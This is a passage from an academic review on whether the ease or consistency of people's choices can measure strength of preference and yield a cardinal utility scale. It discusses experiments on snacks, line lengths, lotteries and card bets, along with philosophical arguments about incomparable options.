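| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

The pooled frequencies violate strong transitivity in 41.8% of the 680 sets of three snacks. If we let tastes differ and require strong transitivity only of each person, no violations remain. In a second dataset, where people judged which of two distorted images was closer to an original, the same change reduces violations from 29.8% to 0.1%. Differences in taste can account for every set of five snacks in Clithero's data but for fewer than 5% of randomly generated sets of five, so they can't explain just any data. Clithero also asked the same people to compare each snack ten times with a 3 Musketeers bar. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar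 to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences.

Some patterns do require differences in difficulty. Suppose a group chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c only 60% of the time. If everyone has a fixed order and makes no errors, at most 10% prefer b to a and at most 10% prefer c to b. At least 80% must then rank a above b above c, and so choose a over c. Si proves that the same 80% minimum holds if people make errors but each person satisfies strong transitivity. If everyone finds the same comparison hardest, these frequencies show that it is {a,c}.

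The rectangle frequencies are within Si's limits. Some inmates may have consistently overestimated tall rectangles and others wide ones, so the pooled results do not prove that any individual found one comparison harder than the other. This objection does not apply to Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment.

### Small improvements and incomparable options

Some hard choices may have no utility gap to measure. Ruth Chang and other philosophers have defended this view with the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose a graduate is choosing between a career in law and one in music.

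1. She prefers neither career to the other.
2. She prefers a law career with a slightly higher salary to the original law career.
3. She does not prefer the better-paid law career to music.

If law and music were equally good for her, anything better than law would also be better than music, so she would prefer the better-paid law career to music. She does not. So although she prefers neither law nor music to the other, they are not equally good for her, and equality cannot explain why she finds the choice hard.

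Economists found a similar problem in choice frequencies, which He and Natenzon trace to a 1958 discussion by Georgescu-Roegen. They also recount a version by the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for minor improvements such as a bell, and the child still hesitates between it and the pony. But when a parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately picks the one with the bell.

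The difference model cannot fit these choices. The gap between the better bicycle and the pony equals the gap between the two bicycles plus the gap between the original bicycle and the pony. If ease measured the size of a gap, the first part of this sum would be large and the second close to zero, so choosing between the better bicycle and the pony should be easy. Moderate utility can fit the child's choices by placing the pony farther from both bicycles than they are from each other, but it still assumes that the pony has a definite utility on the same scale as the bicycles.

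The small-improvement argument challenges that assumption. Some philosophers conclude that options like the two careers are *incomparable*. Chang argues that they are comparable but "on a par", which is different from being better, worse or equally good. On either view, the graduate's preferences violate Suppes and Winet's first axiom, which requires one option to be at least as good as the other. The question of how much more she prefers one career then has no answer. An observer who made her choose between them many times would still find how often she took each one. But treating the one she took more often as better would attribute to her a complete preference order that she does not have.

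One reply is that she may have a definite preference without knowing what it is. Suppose that, as far as she can tell, the utility difference between law and music follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. If a higher salary adds one unit of utility to law, her probability that law is better rises only from 50% to 52%, so the choice remains hard. But she knows that the better-paid law career is better than the original, because everything else about them is the same. The person in Shubatt and Yang's model is uncertain about her own values in much the same way.

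Chang answers this reply with a choice where uncertainty seems less plausible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup, but still not better than the coffee. Unlike a choice between careers, this one involves no unknown facts about the future, and she seems to be the best judge of how the drinks taste to her. A defender of the reply can say that people may be unsure even about this, since they can be bad at comparing two very different pleasures.

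The rectangles partly support the reply. The inmates' choices follow the same pattern as the child's in Savage's story, even though any two rectangles have comparable areas, so the pattern alone is not evidence of incomparability. But the example does not show that careers or drinks are comparable too, because we have no way to measure which is better for someone as we can measure rectangles with a ruler.

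More deliberation might help separate the two explanations. If the graduate is uncertain, learning about both professions should gradually make the better-paid law career either easier to choose or easier to reject. If the careers are incomparable, she could learn everything relevant and still be undecided. But she cannot find out in advance what thirty years as a musician would be like, so lasting indecision is compatible with both explanations.

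### Possible repairs

An observer could restrict the ease proposal to pairs that are equally difficult to compare. In the rectangle experiment, the inmates made fewer mistakes between rectangles of the same shape as the difference in area grew, so frequencies within that group rank the gaps correctly. Suitable pairs are harder to find for other options. In Shubatt and Yang's model, pairs that differ in a single feature always have a ratio of 1, so the observer can't infer the size of the gap from their frequencies. The pairs have to involve trade-offs of the same total size. For example, (10,0) against (0,7) and (11,0) against (0,6) both have a distance of 17, and the second pair, with the larger gap, is easier to choose between. But the observer can tell that the distances are equal only if she already knows how much the person cares about each feature.

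Another approach is to model complexity and correct for it. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, do this for options with observable features. They separate the difference between two options into a part that changes utility and a part that only makes the comparison harder. Choice frequencies determine each part on its own scale, but comparing the two scales takes an additional feature, such as price, that affects utility without affecting complexity. When He and Natenzon fitted the model to the rectangle data, comparing rectangles of different shapes came out about five times as complex as comparing rectangles of the same shape with the same difference in area. (Their text accidentally swaps the two pairs.)

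The correction depends on how the model measures distance. He and Natenzon use a version of straight-line distance, while Shubatt and Yang add up the differences feature by feature. Suppose three features matter equally and the alternative is (0,0,0). Both (4,0,0) and (−1,2,3) are better than it by 4 units. Shubatt and Yang's distances are 4 and 6, so their model makes (4,0,0), which has no drawbacks, easier to choose. The ordinary straight-line distances are 4 and about 3.7, so (−1,2,3) becomes easier to choose despite its drawback. Shubatt and Yang found that alternative distances fit their phone-plan data about as well overall, but that the data clearly rejected those distances' predictions about dominance.

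The model's predictions also depend on what counts as one feature, as the *Supplemental Appendix* to Shubatt and Yang's paper explains. Suppose a book costs $20 plus $5 for shipping at one shop and $23 with free shipping at another. A customer who weighs price and shipping separately sees that the second shop charges $3 more for the book and $5 less for shipping, which gives a ratio of 2/8. If she adds them up first, she sees only a saving of $2, and the ratio is 1. An observer can find out which she does by changing the price and the shipping fee while keeping their total constant. If her choice frequencies stay the same, she is treating price and shipping as one feature.

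Once the observer has a suitable model, choice frequencies do determine utility. Shubatt and Yang prove that these frequencies fix the weights of the features up to a common multiple. However, this result depends mostly on the assumption that features add up. If someone is indifferent between (10,0) and (0,10), the two features must have equal weights, and the observer can learn this from the preference order alone, without knowing how hard any choice was. For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang assume expected utility, which already yields a cardinal scale from preferences between gambles. The objection that such a scale reflects attitudes to risk applies here too. Ease helps to test and fit these models, but it doesn't make the utility scale cardinal.

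Many other kinds of data are also affected by complexity. In choices between phone plans, for example, response times followed the ratio. Varying how long people deliberate may not help either. If the distance between two options stays the same while a person thinks, the reduction in noise multiplies all her log-odds by the same factor, so Ease Consistency holds even though the ease ranking does not match the utility gaps.

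Asking people what each option is worth to them in money introduces a different distortion. In one of Shubatt and Yang's experiments, participants usually chose low-risk lotteries, such as a 94% chance of $4.75, over high-risk ones, such as a 19% chance of $23.50. But on average, they assigned higher cash values to the high-risk lotteries. When other participants instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, they valued the low-risk lotteries more highly. Shubatt and Yang think this happens because people who find a lottery hard to compare with the amounts on a list tend to answer near the middle of the list.

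Under moderate utility, p(x,y) is exactly one half when the two options have the same utility, however complex the comparison is, so distance does not affect this observation. Suppose a tenant takes flat A over flat B 60% of the time and flat C over flat D 90% of the time. Suppose also that she would take A and B equally often if B's rent fell by $80, and C and D equally often if D's rent fell by only $20. If a dollar matters equally to her in both cases, the utility gap between A and B is larger, even though that choice was harder. Suppes and Winet's Jones used the same method, revealing the sizes of utility gaps by what he would pay. The method uses choice frequencies only to find when two options are equally good, and ignores how easy the other choices are. If A and B are incomparable, it may not give a single answer, because the tenant may remain undecided over a range of rents.

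## Whether randomness, confidence and understanding measure the same difficulty

Reports, choice frequencies and response times may give different answers about which of two choices is easier. Chambers and colleagues ask whether such measures would give the same answer under ideal conditions. They leave out response times and imagine someone who reasons perfectly, knows how reliable her own impressions are and reports her confidence honestly.

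### Three measures

In their model, someone chooses between x and y without knowing how much utility either would give her. Each possible pair of utilities is a *state*. At first the options look alike to her, so she thinks each is equally likely to be better. She then receives a *signal*, an impression that depends on the state but may mislead her. She updates her beliefs and picks the option with the higher expected utility. The choice is harder when the signal is less informative, as it might be when she sees a payoff as a long sum of positive and negative amounts instead of a single number.

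Chambers and colleagues compare three measures of difficulty:

- *Randomness* is how close her choice frequencies are to one half. A change makes her choices less random if, in every state, she takes her more frequent option at least as often as before.
- *Confidence* is the probability she assigns, after seeing the signal, to the chosen option being the better one.
- *Understanding* is the expected utility she obtains, averaged over all states.

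An observer can count choices and ask about confidence, but usually can't observe understanding.

### A case in which the measures disagree

Suppose someone is choosing between two insurance policies. The worse one gives her a utility of 0. The better one gives her 10 if it is the only one that covers a serious illness, and 1 if it just has better dental cover. The insurer replaces its leaflet with one that explains dental cover more clearly and illness cover slightly less clearly. The table shows how often she picks the better policy in four equally likely states, with figures from Chambers and colleagues.

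| State | Picks the better policy, old leaflet | Picks the better policy, new leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| x better by 10 | 49% | 48% |
| y better by 10 | 50% | 48% |
| x better by 1 | 90% | 95% |
| y better by 1 | 90% | 95% |

With the new leaflet, her choices are less random in all four states. In the top two rows this is because she chooses the worse policy more often, 52% of the time instead of 51% or 50%. Her average confidence rises from about 70% to 71.5%, but her expected utility falls from 2.925 to 2.875. The new leaflet therefore makes the choice easier as measured by randomness and confidence, but harder as measured by expected utility.

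The measures disagree because only understanding depends on how much she loses from each mistake. The new leaflet prevents five mistakes in a hundred in each of the bottom two rows, so she gains 0.05 in each. It adds one mistake in a hundred in the first row and two in the second, so she loses 0.1 and 0.2. Confidence counts all mistakes equally. Randomness depends only on whether she usually makes a choice, not on whether that choice is a mistake.

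In another of their examples, confidence falls as understanding improves. One of two identical envelopes contains a euro, and the other contains a ticket with a 2% chance of 100 euros. Someone who cares only about the average payoff can do no better than pick at random, which is worth 1.50 euros on average. Her confidence that she has the better envelope is 50%. If she learns which envelope contains the euro, she takes the ticket every time, because it is worth 2 euros on average. But her confidence that the ticket will turn out better than the euro is only 2%.

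More information can also make choices more random. Suppose x and y are equally likely to be better, and a glance at them suggests x 90% of the time when x is better and 80% of the time when y is better. A person who glances once follows the suggestion. If she glances twice, she should choose x only if both glances suggest it, which happens 81% of the time when x is better and 64% of the time when y is better. She now picks the better option 58.5% of the time instead of 55%, but how often she chooses x moves closer to half the time in both cases. An observer therefore cannot assume that longer deliberation makes choices more consistent, even if it improves them.

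### When the measures agree

Chambers and colleagues call a change in the signal an *aligned shift* if, in some state, it replaces signals that lead to the worse option with signals that lead to the better one. If the state has probability π, the options differ by g in utility and the shift moves a probability of ε, her expected utility rises by επg. Her average confidence also rises, whichever option she chooses. If no options or signals are tied, a change is a series of aligned shifts exactly when it doesn't make her less likely to choose correctly in any state. The new leaflet fails this condition in the top two rows.

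For randomness to fall as well, she must already choose correctly at least half the time in every state. The shopper who grew up with one brand of yoghurt did not meet this condition. As she deliberated longer, she chose the better yoghurt 27%, then 50%, then 73% of the time, so her choices became more random before they became less random. When people are right at least half the time in every state, less randomness in every state guarantees better understanding, but the converse does not hold.

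All three measures agree when choices follow a logit model and only the noise level changes. They also agree in the usual model with normally distributed values and errors. Many researchers assume one of these models, which may explain why they expect the measures to agree.

An observer also has to compare randomness state by state, because pooling choices across states can make a consistent person look random, as with the customer who wants curry on cold days and salad on warm ones. For confidence, the observer has to take the average over states, because an aligned shift guarantees an increase only in that average.

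### Rewards for correct answers and payments for switching

In many perceptual experiments, people earn the same reward for every correct answer, however close the alternatives are. Average confidence and understanding are then identical, because the expected reward is the probability of being right. If the insurer paid someone to name the better policy, she would earn more with the new leaflet, since she would be right 71.5% of the time instead of 69.75%, but if she were choosing a policy for herself, she would be better off with the old one. Confidence in judgements about dots or line lengths can therefore be a good guide to performance without showing how well people choose for themselves. Even when every correct answer earns the same reward, better performance can come with more randomness.

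Economists often measure strength of preference by the compensation someone would need to switch to the option she did not choose. Chambers and colleagues prove that, if this compensation is measured in units of utility, its average always ranks signals by understanding. The compensation equals the expected difference in utility between the chosen option and the other one. A coin toss would give her the average of the two, so the compensation is twice what she gains by choosing instead. For the insurance policies, a coin toss is worth 2.75, and the average compensation is 0.35 with the old leaflet and 0.25 with the new one.

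This result is of limited use to someone building a utility scale. People state payments in money, and converting money into utility requires the very scale being built, unless the stakes are small enough for utility to be roughly proportional to money. The payment also depends on what the person knows, so the new leaflet lowers it without changing what either policy is worth to her.

### Comparing different pairs

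So far, only the signal has changed, while the two options have stayed the same. An ease ranking has to compare {a,b} with {c,d}, where the utilities differ too. Chambers and colleagues extend their conditions to this case by matching each state of one pair with a state of the other in which the corresponding option is better. If, in every match, she is at least as likely to choose correctly from the second pair as from the first, her average confidence is at least as high for the second pair. If she is also right at least half the time in every state of both pairs, her choices from the second pair are less random.

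The conditions leave out expected utility because each pair may have its own utility function with its own unit. If one person had a single utility scale, both pairs would share a unit, but the ease ranking is supposed to provide that scale. Even a common unit would not settle which choice she understands better, for example if she chooses between two films that differ by 1 in utility and two flats that differ by 10, and in each pair either option is equally likely to be better.

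| | Films | Flats |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | 90% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 80% |
| Average loss from mistakes | 0.1 | 2 |
| Average gain over a coin toss | 0.4 | 3 |
| Share of the possible gain | 80% | 60% |
| Average payment to switch | 0.8 | 6 |

Choosing between the films is easier when measured by frequency, confidence, average loss or share of the possible gain. But she gains more by choosing between the flats, and would need a larger payment to switch. Only the gain and the payment rank the two utility gaps correctly, and neither is what people ordinarily mean by ease.

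### What people report

Real people may misjudge their own accuracy, or understand a question about confidence differently from the researcher. In *Complex for Whom?*, Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) recorded deliberation time and confidence for 976 online participants. Participants could change their answer until time ran out. Any bonus depended on the answer selected at a randomly drawn second, so they had a reason to enter their best answer as soon as they had one. They then rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that their answer was the best option for them. Agranov and colleagues classified each answer as fast or slow, and as confident or not, relative to the median for similar tasks.

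Response time and confidence sometimes agreed with an independent measure of difficulty. For a pair of lotteries that was simple according to an index of likely errors, 43% of answers were fast and confident, compared with 24% for a difficult pair. But across five tasks with correct answers, neither average time nor average confidence rose or fell steadily with accuracy. In most tasks, 20–30% of answers were fast but not confident. Some of the participants who gave these answers may have given up, and an observer who looked only at response times would conclude that they had found the task easy.

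One pair of tasks shows that a task can be harder without people answering more slowly or less confidently. A participant and two computers vote on whether a ball is red or blue, and the majority decides. If the ball is red, both computers vote red, and if it is blue, each votes blue half the time. The participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue, so she should vote blue. Some participants had to work this out, while others were asked only how they would vote if the computers disagreed. The second group did better, but the mix of fast, slow, confident and unconfident answers was similar in both groups, so the first group apparently did not notice that their task was harder.

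Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, asked 600 people why they were not fully confident in some of their choices. Participants rated eight reasons, only one of which was that the options were nearly equally good. For half of the choices involving risk, the top-rated reason was that they could not be sure what their chosen option would pay. Reasons that suggested a poorly made decision, such as misunderstanding the options or relying on a mental shortcut, were rated highest for 22% of these choices and 52% of choices without risk. The same confidence rating can therefore mean different things in different tasks.

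Bernheim and colleagues suspect that people often report doubt about how a choice will turn out rather than about whether they chose well. In the envelope case, someone who takes the ticket may be certain that she chose well and still think it 98% likely that she will end up with nothing.

In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) reply that risk makes the decision itself harder. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question for those who had cited the uncertain payoff as a reason. When it was the top-rated reason, people said in 74% of answers that not knowing the payoff made them unsure which lottery they preferred. In the rest, they said only that they didn't know how much they would get. In a separate dataset of 948 choices between a lottery and a safe amount, people also chose less consistently when the lottery's payoffs varied more. This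 is good evidence that most participants understood the question. But it does not help the ease proposal, because a riskier lottery could then lower both confidence and consistency without being closer in utility to the alternative. Enke and Graeber also agree that low confidence is not a reliable sign of a mistake.

### What a claim about ease has to specify

A researcher who reports that someone found it easier to choose between two films than between two flats should say whether that person chose more consistently, felt surer or lost less through mistakes. Choice frequencies are hard to interpret unless readers know whether they come from one person facing the same two options repeatedly or from a mixture of people and occasions. The exact wording of a confidence question matters because people may be sure of a decision but unsure of its outcome. The researcher should also say whether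 participants received the option they chose or a fixed reward for a correct answer.

Because the two pairs differ, the researcher must justify assuming that the chosen measure rises with the utility gap and with nothing else. Evidence that this holds for choice frequencies does not show that it holds for confidence. If the two measures rank a person's choices differently, they cannot both lead to the same utility scale, and at most one of the scales can match her strengths of preference. Choosing between them requires separate evidence about strength of preference.

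## Experiments that measure strength of preference separately

To test whether ease tracks strength of preference, researchers need a measure of strength that does not come from the ease data. Suppose a researcher watches someone accept or refuse many bets and uses logit or probit to fit a utility function to the person's choices. Both models assume that errors get rarer as the utility difference grows, and fitting them means finding the utilities that make the choices match this pattern as closely as possible. If the researcher then plots the same choices against those utilities, the pattern can appear even if the choices had nothing to do with utility.

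A simulation shows how misleading this can be. The researchers who ran the card-betting experiment described below simulated 93 people and let chance decide 170 choices for each. When they fitted utilities to all of these choices, choice frequencies rose smoothly with the utility difference. If a simulated person happened to accept many risky bets, her fitted utilities implied that she was fond of risk and so favoured the bets she had accepted. When the researchers instead fitted utilities to half of the choices and plotted the other half, the pattern disappeared.

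Konovalov and Krajbich's comparison of response times with strength of preference was partly circular in this way. Berlinghieri and colleagues had a better check because they could compare the utilities they estimated with chances of winning that they had set. Researchers can get an independent measure from several sources, each with its own weakness.

| Source of the measure | Why it is independent | What can still go wrong |
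|---|---|---|
| Values set by the experimenter | The experimenter knows what each option pays | People may find it hard to work out the values, however much they care about them |
| Utilities estimated from other choices | One set of choices supplies the utilities and another supplies the test | The estimates depend on assumptions about risk and errors |
| Direct ratings | People say how much better their chosen option is | They may report how sure they are instead |

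Ease and separately measured strength of preference can agree to different degrees. Ease may rise with strength only on average, just as taller people are heavier on average but a taller person can weigh less than a shorter one. It would be a stronger result if ease ranked individual pairs of options correctly by strength of preference. A cardinal scale also requires the gaps between options to add up, as in Suppes and Winet's Axiom 9.

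### Bets on cards

The card-betting experiment, published in 2022, used utilities estimated from other choices. In each of 170 rounds, participants saw one card from a red deck and two from a black deck. Each deck was numbered from 1 to 10. Participants could pass, or pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would be higher than the red one. Suppose the red card is an 8 and the black cards are a 2 and a 4. Two of the eight remaining black cards would win, so the chance of winning is one in four and a fair prize would be 40 cents. If the prize is 24 cents, most people should pass, but someone who enjoys risk might reasonably bet.

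This design separates the value of a bet from the numbers on the cards. If the black cards had been a 1 and a 7, the chance of winning would still be one in four, even though 7 is much closer to 8 than 4 is. People are slower and less accurate at comparing numbers that are close together, and in other experiments that difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of close utilities.

The researchers estimated each person's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered rounds and used it to calculate utility differences for the even-numbered rounds, and vice versa. The 93 participants in the analysis chose against their estimated utilities 27% of the time on average. They did so about half the time near indifference and almost never when the utility difference was very large. They also took longest to choose near indifference. Differences in average winnings, which ignore attitudes to risk, predicted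 errors less well and showed no such relation to response times.

Once the researchers controlled for utility, the numbers on the cards had no clear effect on errors but still affected response times. People decided faster when the red card and the latest black card were further apart, even though this distance did not affect the bet's value. Response times therefore reflected something besides the utility difference, even in this simple task.

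These results are good evidence that errors and response times fall on average as the utility difference grows. The pattern held when the researchers changed their assumptions about utility and errors. However, the curves combine the choices of 93 people, so they do not show that ease would rank one person's choices correctly. They also do not establish a cardinal scale, because the researchers assumed a form for the utility function. Baccelli and Mongin's objection to utilities inferred from gambles also applies.

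### Choosing the longer line

In other experiments, the researchers decide what each option is worth. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, paid 119 people according to the length of the line they chose from each pair. Participants could look at only one line at a time but could switch between the two as often as they liked. Every ten pixels (about half a centimetre) added $1 to the payment in half the trials and 50 cents in the other half. The table shows how often participants chose the longer line.

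| Difference in length | Longer line 160 pixels | Longer line 240 pixels | Longer line 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 55.5% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 5 pixels | 76.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 10 pixels | 89.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| 20 pixels | 98.3% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| 40 pixels | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |

Accuracy rises gradually down each column, from roughly chance to near certainty, and response times fall as the difference in length grows. For lines of similar length, ranking the comparisons by ease therefore ranks the differences in length almost perfectly.

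Comparisons across columns work less well. A difference of 10 pixels was worth the same amount of money at every length, but people found it much easier to see between short lines than between long ones. Under logit, the log-odds are 2.14 for the short lines and 1.27 for the long ones, so an observer would conclude that the gap in value was about 1.7 times as large for the short lines. Ease can even put the gaps in the wrong order. People chose a 320-pixel line over a 305-pixel one only 84.0% of the time, less often than they chose 160 pixels over 150, although the extra money was 50% greater.

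Doubling the payment doubled every gap in money, but accuracy did not improve. This counts against the reply that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already earning more. Participants also looked at the lines more often when the payment was higher and, in Duffy and Smith's main analysis, took slightly longer. If response times measured the gap in value, participants should have been faster. The choice frequencies may support a cardinal scale of how long the lines looked, but not of what the lines were worth to participants.

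Wrong choices also took longer than right ones, by roughly a second after Duffy and Smith adjusted for the lengths of the lines, the payment and differences between people. The gap shrank from more than two seconds at the start of the session to almost zero by the end. *An economist and a psychologist form a line* (Duffy and Smith, 2020) reports the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which 112 people chose among two to six lines. Wrong choices took 15.7 seconds on average and right ones 12.3, and the difference remained within each level of difficulty. People had looked at the longest line in 99% of the trials they got wrong, so they rarely made mistakes by overlooking it.

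Slower mistakes fit a drift-diffusion model with a falling threshold better than one with a constant threshold. They could also arise because some people, or some occasions, are both slower and less accurate. To rule this out, Duffy and Smith checked whether the residuals in their regressions were correlated with choosing the right line. This check is weak because least-squares regression makes the ordinary correlation zero by construction. Whatever the cause, an observer who times a single choice cannot tell how much of the delay comes from the closeness of the options and how much from what made the person choose wrongly.

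### Noise or deliberate randomisation?

People choosing between gambles may want to vary their choices, whereas someone judging which of two lines is longer has no reason to choose the shorter one on purpose. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, model someone who prefers some mixture of the options to any single option, and who chooses inconsistently to get it. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, reported evidence for this kind of explanation. They asked people the same questions several times, either far apart or in a row after warning them that the questions would repeat. A large majority gave inconsistent answers in both cases. People who change their answers when asked a question three times in a row, knowing it is the same question, seem to be doing so on purpose.

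Agranov and Ortoleva also argued that utility differences did little to explain the inconsistency. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to the gambles used in the experiment. The average payoffs differed by $15 to $60 in the pairs that Agranov and Ortoleva called easy, and by at most $7.25 in the hard pairs. No pairs fell between these ranges, so the labels "easy" and "hard" already contained most of the information about utility differences. A regression that included both the labels and the differences could not separate their effects.

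Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran an experiment with 103 students in Zurich. Each student chose between the lotteries in 37 pairs four times, with other choices in between, and in 20 further pairs once. The researchers estimated utilities from only the 20 further pairs. Later, for each of the 37 pairs, students chose the contents of an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. They could pick four balls for the same lottery or any mixture of the two. A student who had varied her earlier choices to get a three-to-one mixture could now choose that mixture directly.

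The students gave the same answer all four times in 81% of cases. Their average consistency was higher on pairs that were further apart in estimated utility, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs. The counts below, from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' results, compare the repeated choices with the urns.

| Repeated choices | Later chose a mixture | Later chose a single lottery |
|---|---|---|
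| Same lottery all four times | 581 | 2,514 |
| Both lotteries at least once | 364 | 352 |

In about half of the inconsistent cases, the student wanted no mixture when offered one. If people were inconsistent because they wanted mixtures, most inconsistent cases should be in the middle column. And in 61% of the cases where a student asked for a mixture, she had earlier taken the same lottery every time. Inconsistent students were still more likely to ask for a mixture, doing so in 51% of cases, compared with 19% for consistent students. We would expect some of this difference under either explanation, since students also asked for mixtures more often when the utilities were close.

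When students asked for a mixture, the shares in the urn matched the shares in their repeated choices in only 15% of cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat this as a rejection of deliberate randomisation, but exact matching is a demanding standard. Someone who randomises afresh each time will produce exactly the mixture they want over four choices only 42% of the time if it is three-to-one, and 38% if it is even. If every student who asked for a mixture had randomised this way, we would expect matches in about 40% of cases. The actual figure is still far lower, so the conclusion holds. A defender of deliberate randomisation could reply that the urns made people want mixtures they had not thought of before.

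In a second experiment, 225 people online could choose one of two lotteries or let a coin decide, at no cost. In half of the choices, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved all the payoffs, which brought the options closer in utility. Participants used the coin in 5.5% of these choices and in 4.7% of the others. This small increase supports the idea that people use the coin more when the options are closer in utility, but halving the payoffs also gave them less reason to think carefully.

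People used the coin even less when they had to pay for it. In a third experiment with 221 people, use fell from 11.9% when the coin was free to 4.5% when it cost between 10 and 50 pence, and 165 people never paid for it. By contrast, when the same people faced a pair four times without a coin, they answered inconsistently in 32% of cases. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked about this afterwards, only ten participants described something like hedging. Some inconsistency is therefore deliberate, but these results suggest that most is not.

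Ruling out deliberate randomisation as the main cause does not show that the utility difference is the main cause. In the Zurich experiment, this difference explained only about 5% of the variation in consistency between individual cases. Part of the rest is chance, because four repetitions measure consistency only roughly. But the students almost always took a certain 103 points over a certain 98, and only four of the 103 students were ever inconsistent. The hard pairs produced inconsistency in about half of all cases, even though some of them differed more in average payoff. This is again the effect of dominance, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that models which add noise to each option's utility cannot explain it.

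In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's design and found that inconsistency depended on conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes. They present this as evidence against explanations based on difficulty, but a conflict between features can itself make a comparison hard, as Shubatt and Yang's phone plans show.

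The lottery experiments therefore support a relation between consistency and utility differences on average, but they don't justify using consistency to rank the individual pairs, let alone to build a cardinal scale.

### Asking people directly

Researchers can also ask people how much better they find the option they chose. In snack experiments, people choose more consistently between snacks whose ratings are further apart. This supports an average relation between consistency and strength of preference without relying on utilities fitted to the choices, but it assumes that differences in ratings reflect strength of preference.

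An experiment at the University of East Anglia gives some reason to doubt this. Each of its 138 participants chose one lottery from each of 100 pairs and moved a slider to show how much better it was, from "slightly better" to "very much better". The ratings responded sensibly when the experimenters improved one lottery. But almost two thirds of the highest possible ratings (883 of 1,359) were for pairs in which one lottery dominated the other. Some people may have used the slider to show how certain they were of being right. If so, ratings and ease can agree because both reflect dominance, even when the dominant lottery is only slightly better.

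The ratings also did not match differences on a single utility scale. One group compared each of two bets, a 90% chance of £10 and a 25% chance of £40, with a sure £8 and a sure £4. If ratings followed utility differences, replacing £8 with £4 would add the same amount to both differences, so the bet rated higher against £8 would also be rated higher against £4. Instead, the average rating was higher for the riskier bet against £8 and for the safer bet against £4. With £4 in place of £8, 52 people moved towards the safer bet and only 10 towards the riskier one, so the shift was not due to a few unusual people.

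Asking for amounts of money instead of ratings does not remove the difficulty. *On the Measurement of Strength of Preference in Units of Money* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2014) found that the amounts people stated were systematically higher than their later choices implied, despite extensive efforts to improve the questions.

### Do the gaps add up?

None of these experiments directly tests whether measures of ease satisfy Axiom 9, which requires adjacent gaps to add up consistently. The card-betting experiment could not, because every choice was between a bet and passing, never between two bets. In the Zurich experiment, each lottery appeared in only one of the 37 pairs, so there were no adjacent gaps to combine. The closest to a test is the experiment reported by Pan, in which repeated choices between gambles contradicted the difference model as a whole.

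Duffy and Smith tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires only that a choice across a gap be at least as easy as the choices across the smaller gaps inside it. This condition held in 54 of 56 sets of three lines. When they simulated their experiment 100 times with a difference model, the median result was also 54.

Their published frequencies also allow a rough check of whether the differences add up. Participants chose a line of 250 pixels over one of 240 in 84.5% of trials, and 240 over 230 in 79.4%. Adding the log-odds of these two choices predicts that they would choose 250 over 230 in 95.4% of trials, and they did so in 95.8%. For lines of 250, 242 and 232 pixels, the same calculation predicts that they would choose the longest over the shortest in 93.5% of trials, and they did so in 92.9%.

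Smaller gaps fit less neatly:

| First set of lines | Chose the longer | Second set of lines | Chose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or 248 | 52.9% | 246 or 244 | 58.0% |
| 248 or 246 | 58.8% | 244 or 242 | 60.1% |
| 250 or 246 | 70.6% | 246 or 242 | 65.1% |

Both parts of the gap were harder in the first set, yet the whole gap was easier, which contradicts Axiom 9 if we treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With 238 choices for each pair, the difference between 70.6% and 65.1% could easily be due to chance. An experimenter would need about 1,100 choices for each pair to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Duffy and Smith could pool the choices of 119 people because everyone earned more for a longer line. People's preferences for meals or careers differ, so the experimenter would have to collect all the choices from one person, who would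 start to remember her earlier answers long before the end.

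## What a utility scale built from ease can be used for

Suppose someone's ease ranking satisfied the axioms, so that an observer could work out her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. The friend with four outings might again have utilities of 10 for the movie, 7 for the concert, 3 for the museum and 1 for the hike. The observer might use these numbers to predict which choices she will get wrong when rushed, or which gambles she will accept. They might also seem to help decide whether she or someone else should get the last cinema ticket. Predicting her mistakes requires only that the numbers represent ease, but the other uses require further assumptions.

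### Differences or ratios

The observer can also represent the ease ranking by ratios instead of differences. Raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 1,024 for the movie, 128 for the concert, 8 for the museum and 2 for the hike. A choice is then easier when the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one is higher. The six ratios are 512, 128, 64, 16, 8 and 4, which rank the choices in the same order as the differences of 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2.

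The scale is therefore cardinal only in the relative sense explained at the start. Baccelli and Mongin contrast this with "absolutely cardinal" utility, which would be unique whatever the form of the representation. They doubt that decision theory will ever achieve such a utility. On the original scale, the friend prefers the movie to the concert 1.5 times as strongly as the museum to the hike, because the differences are 3 and 2. Is 1.5 just a product of the convention?

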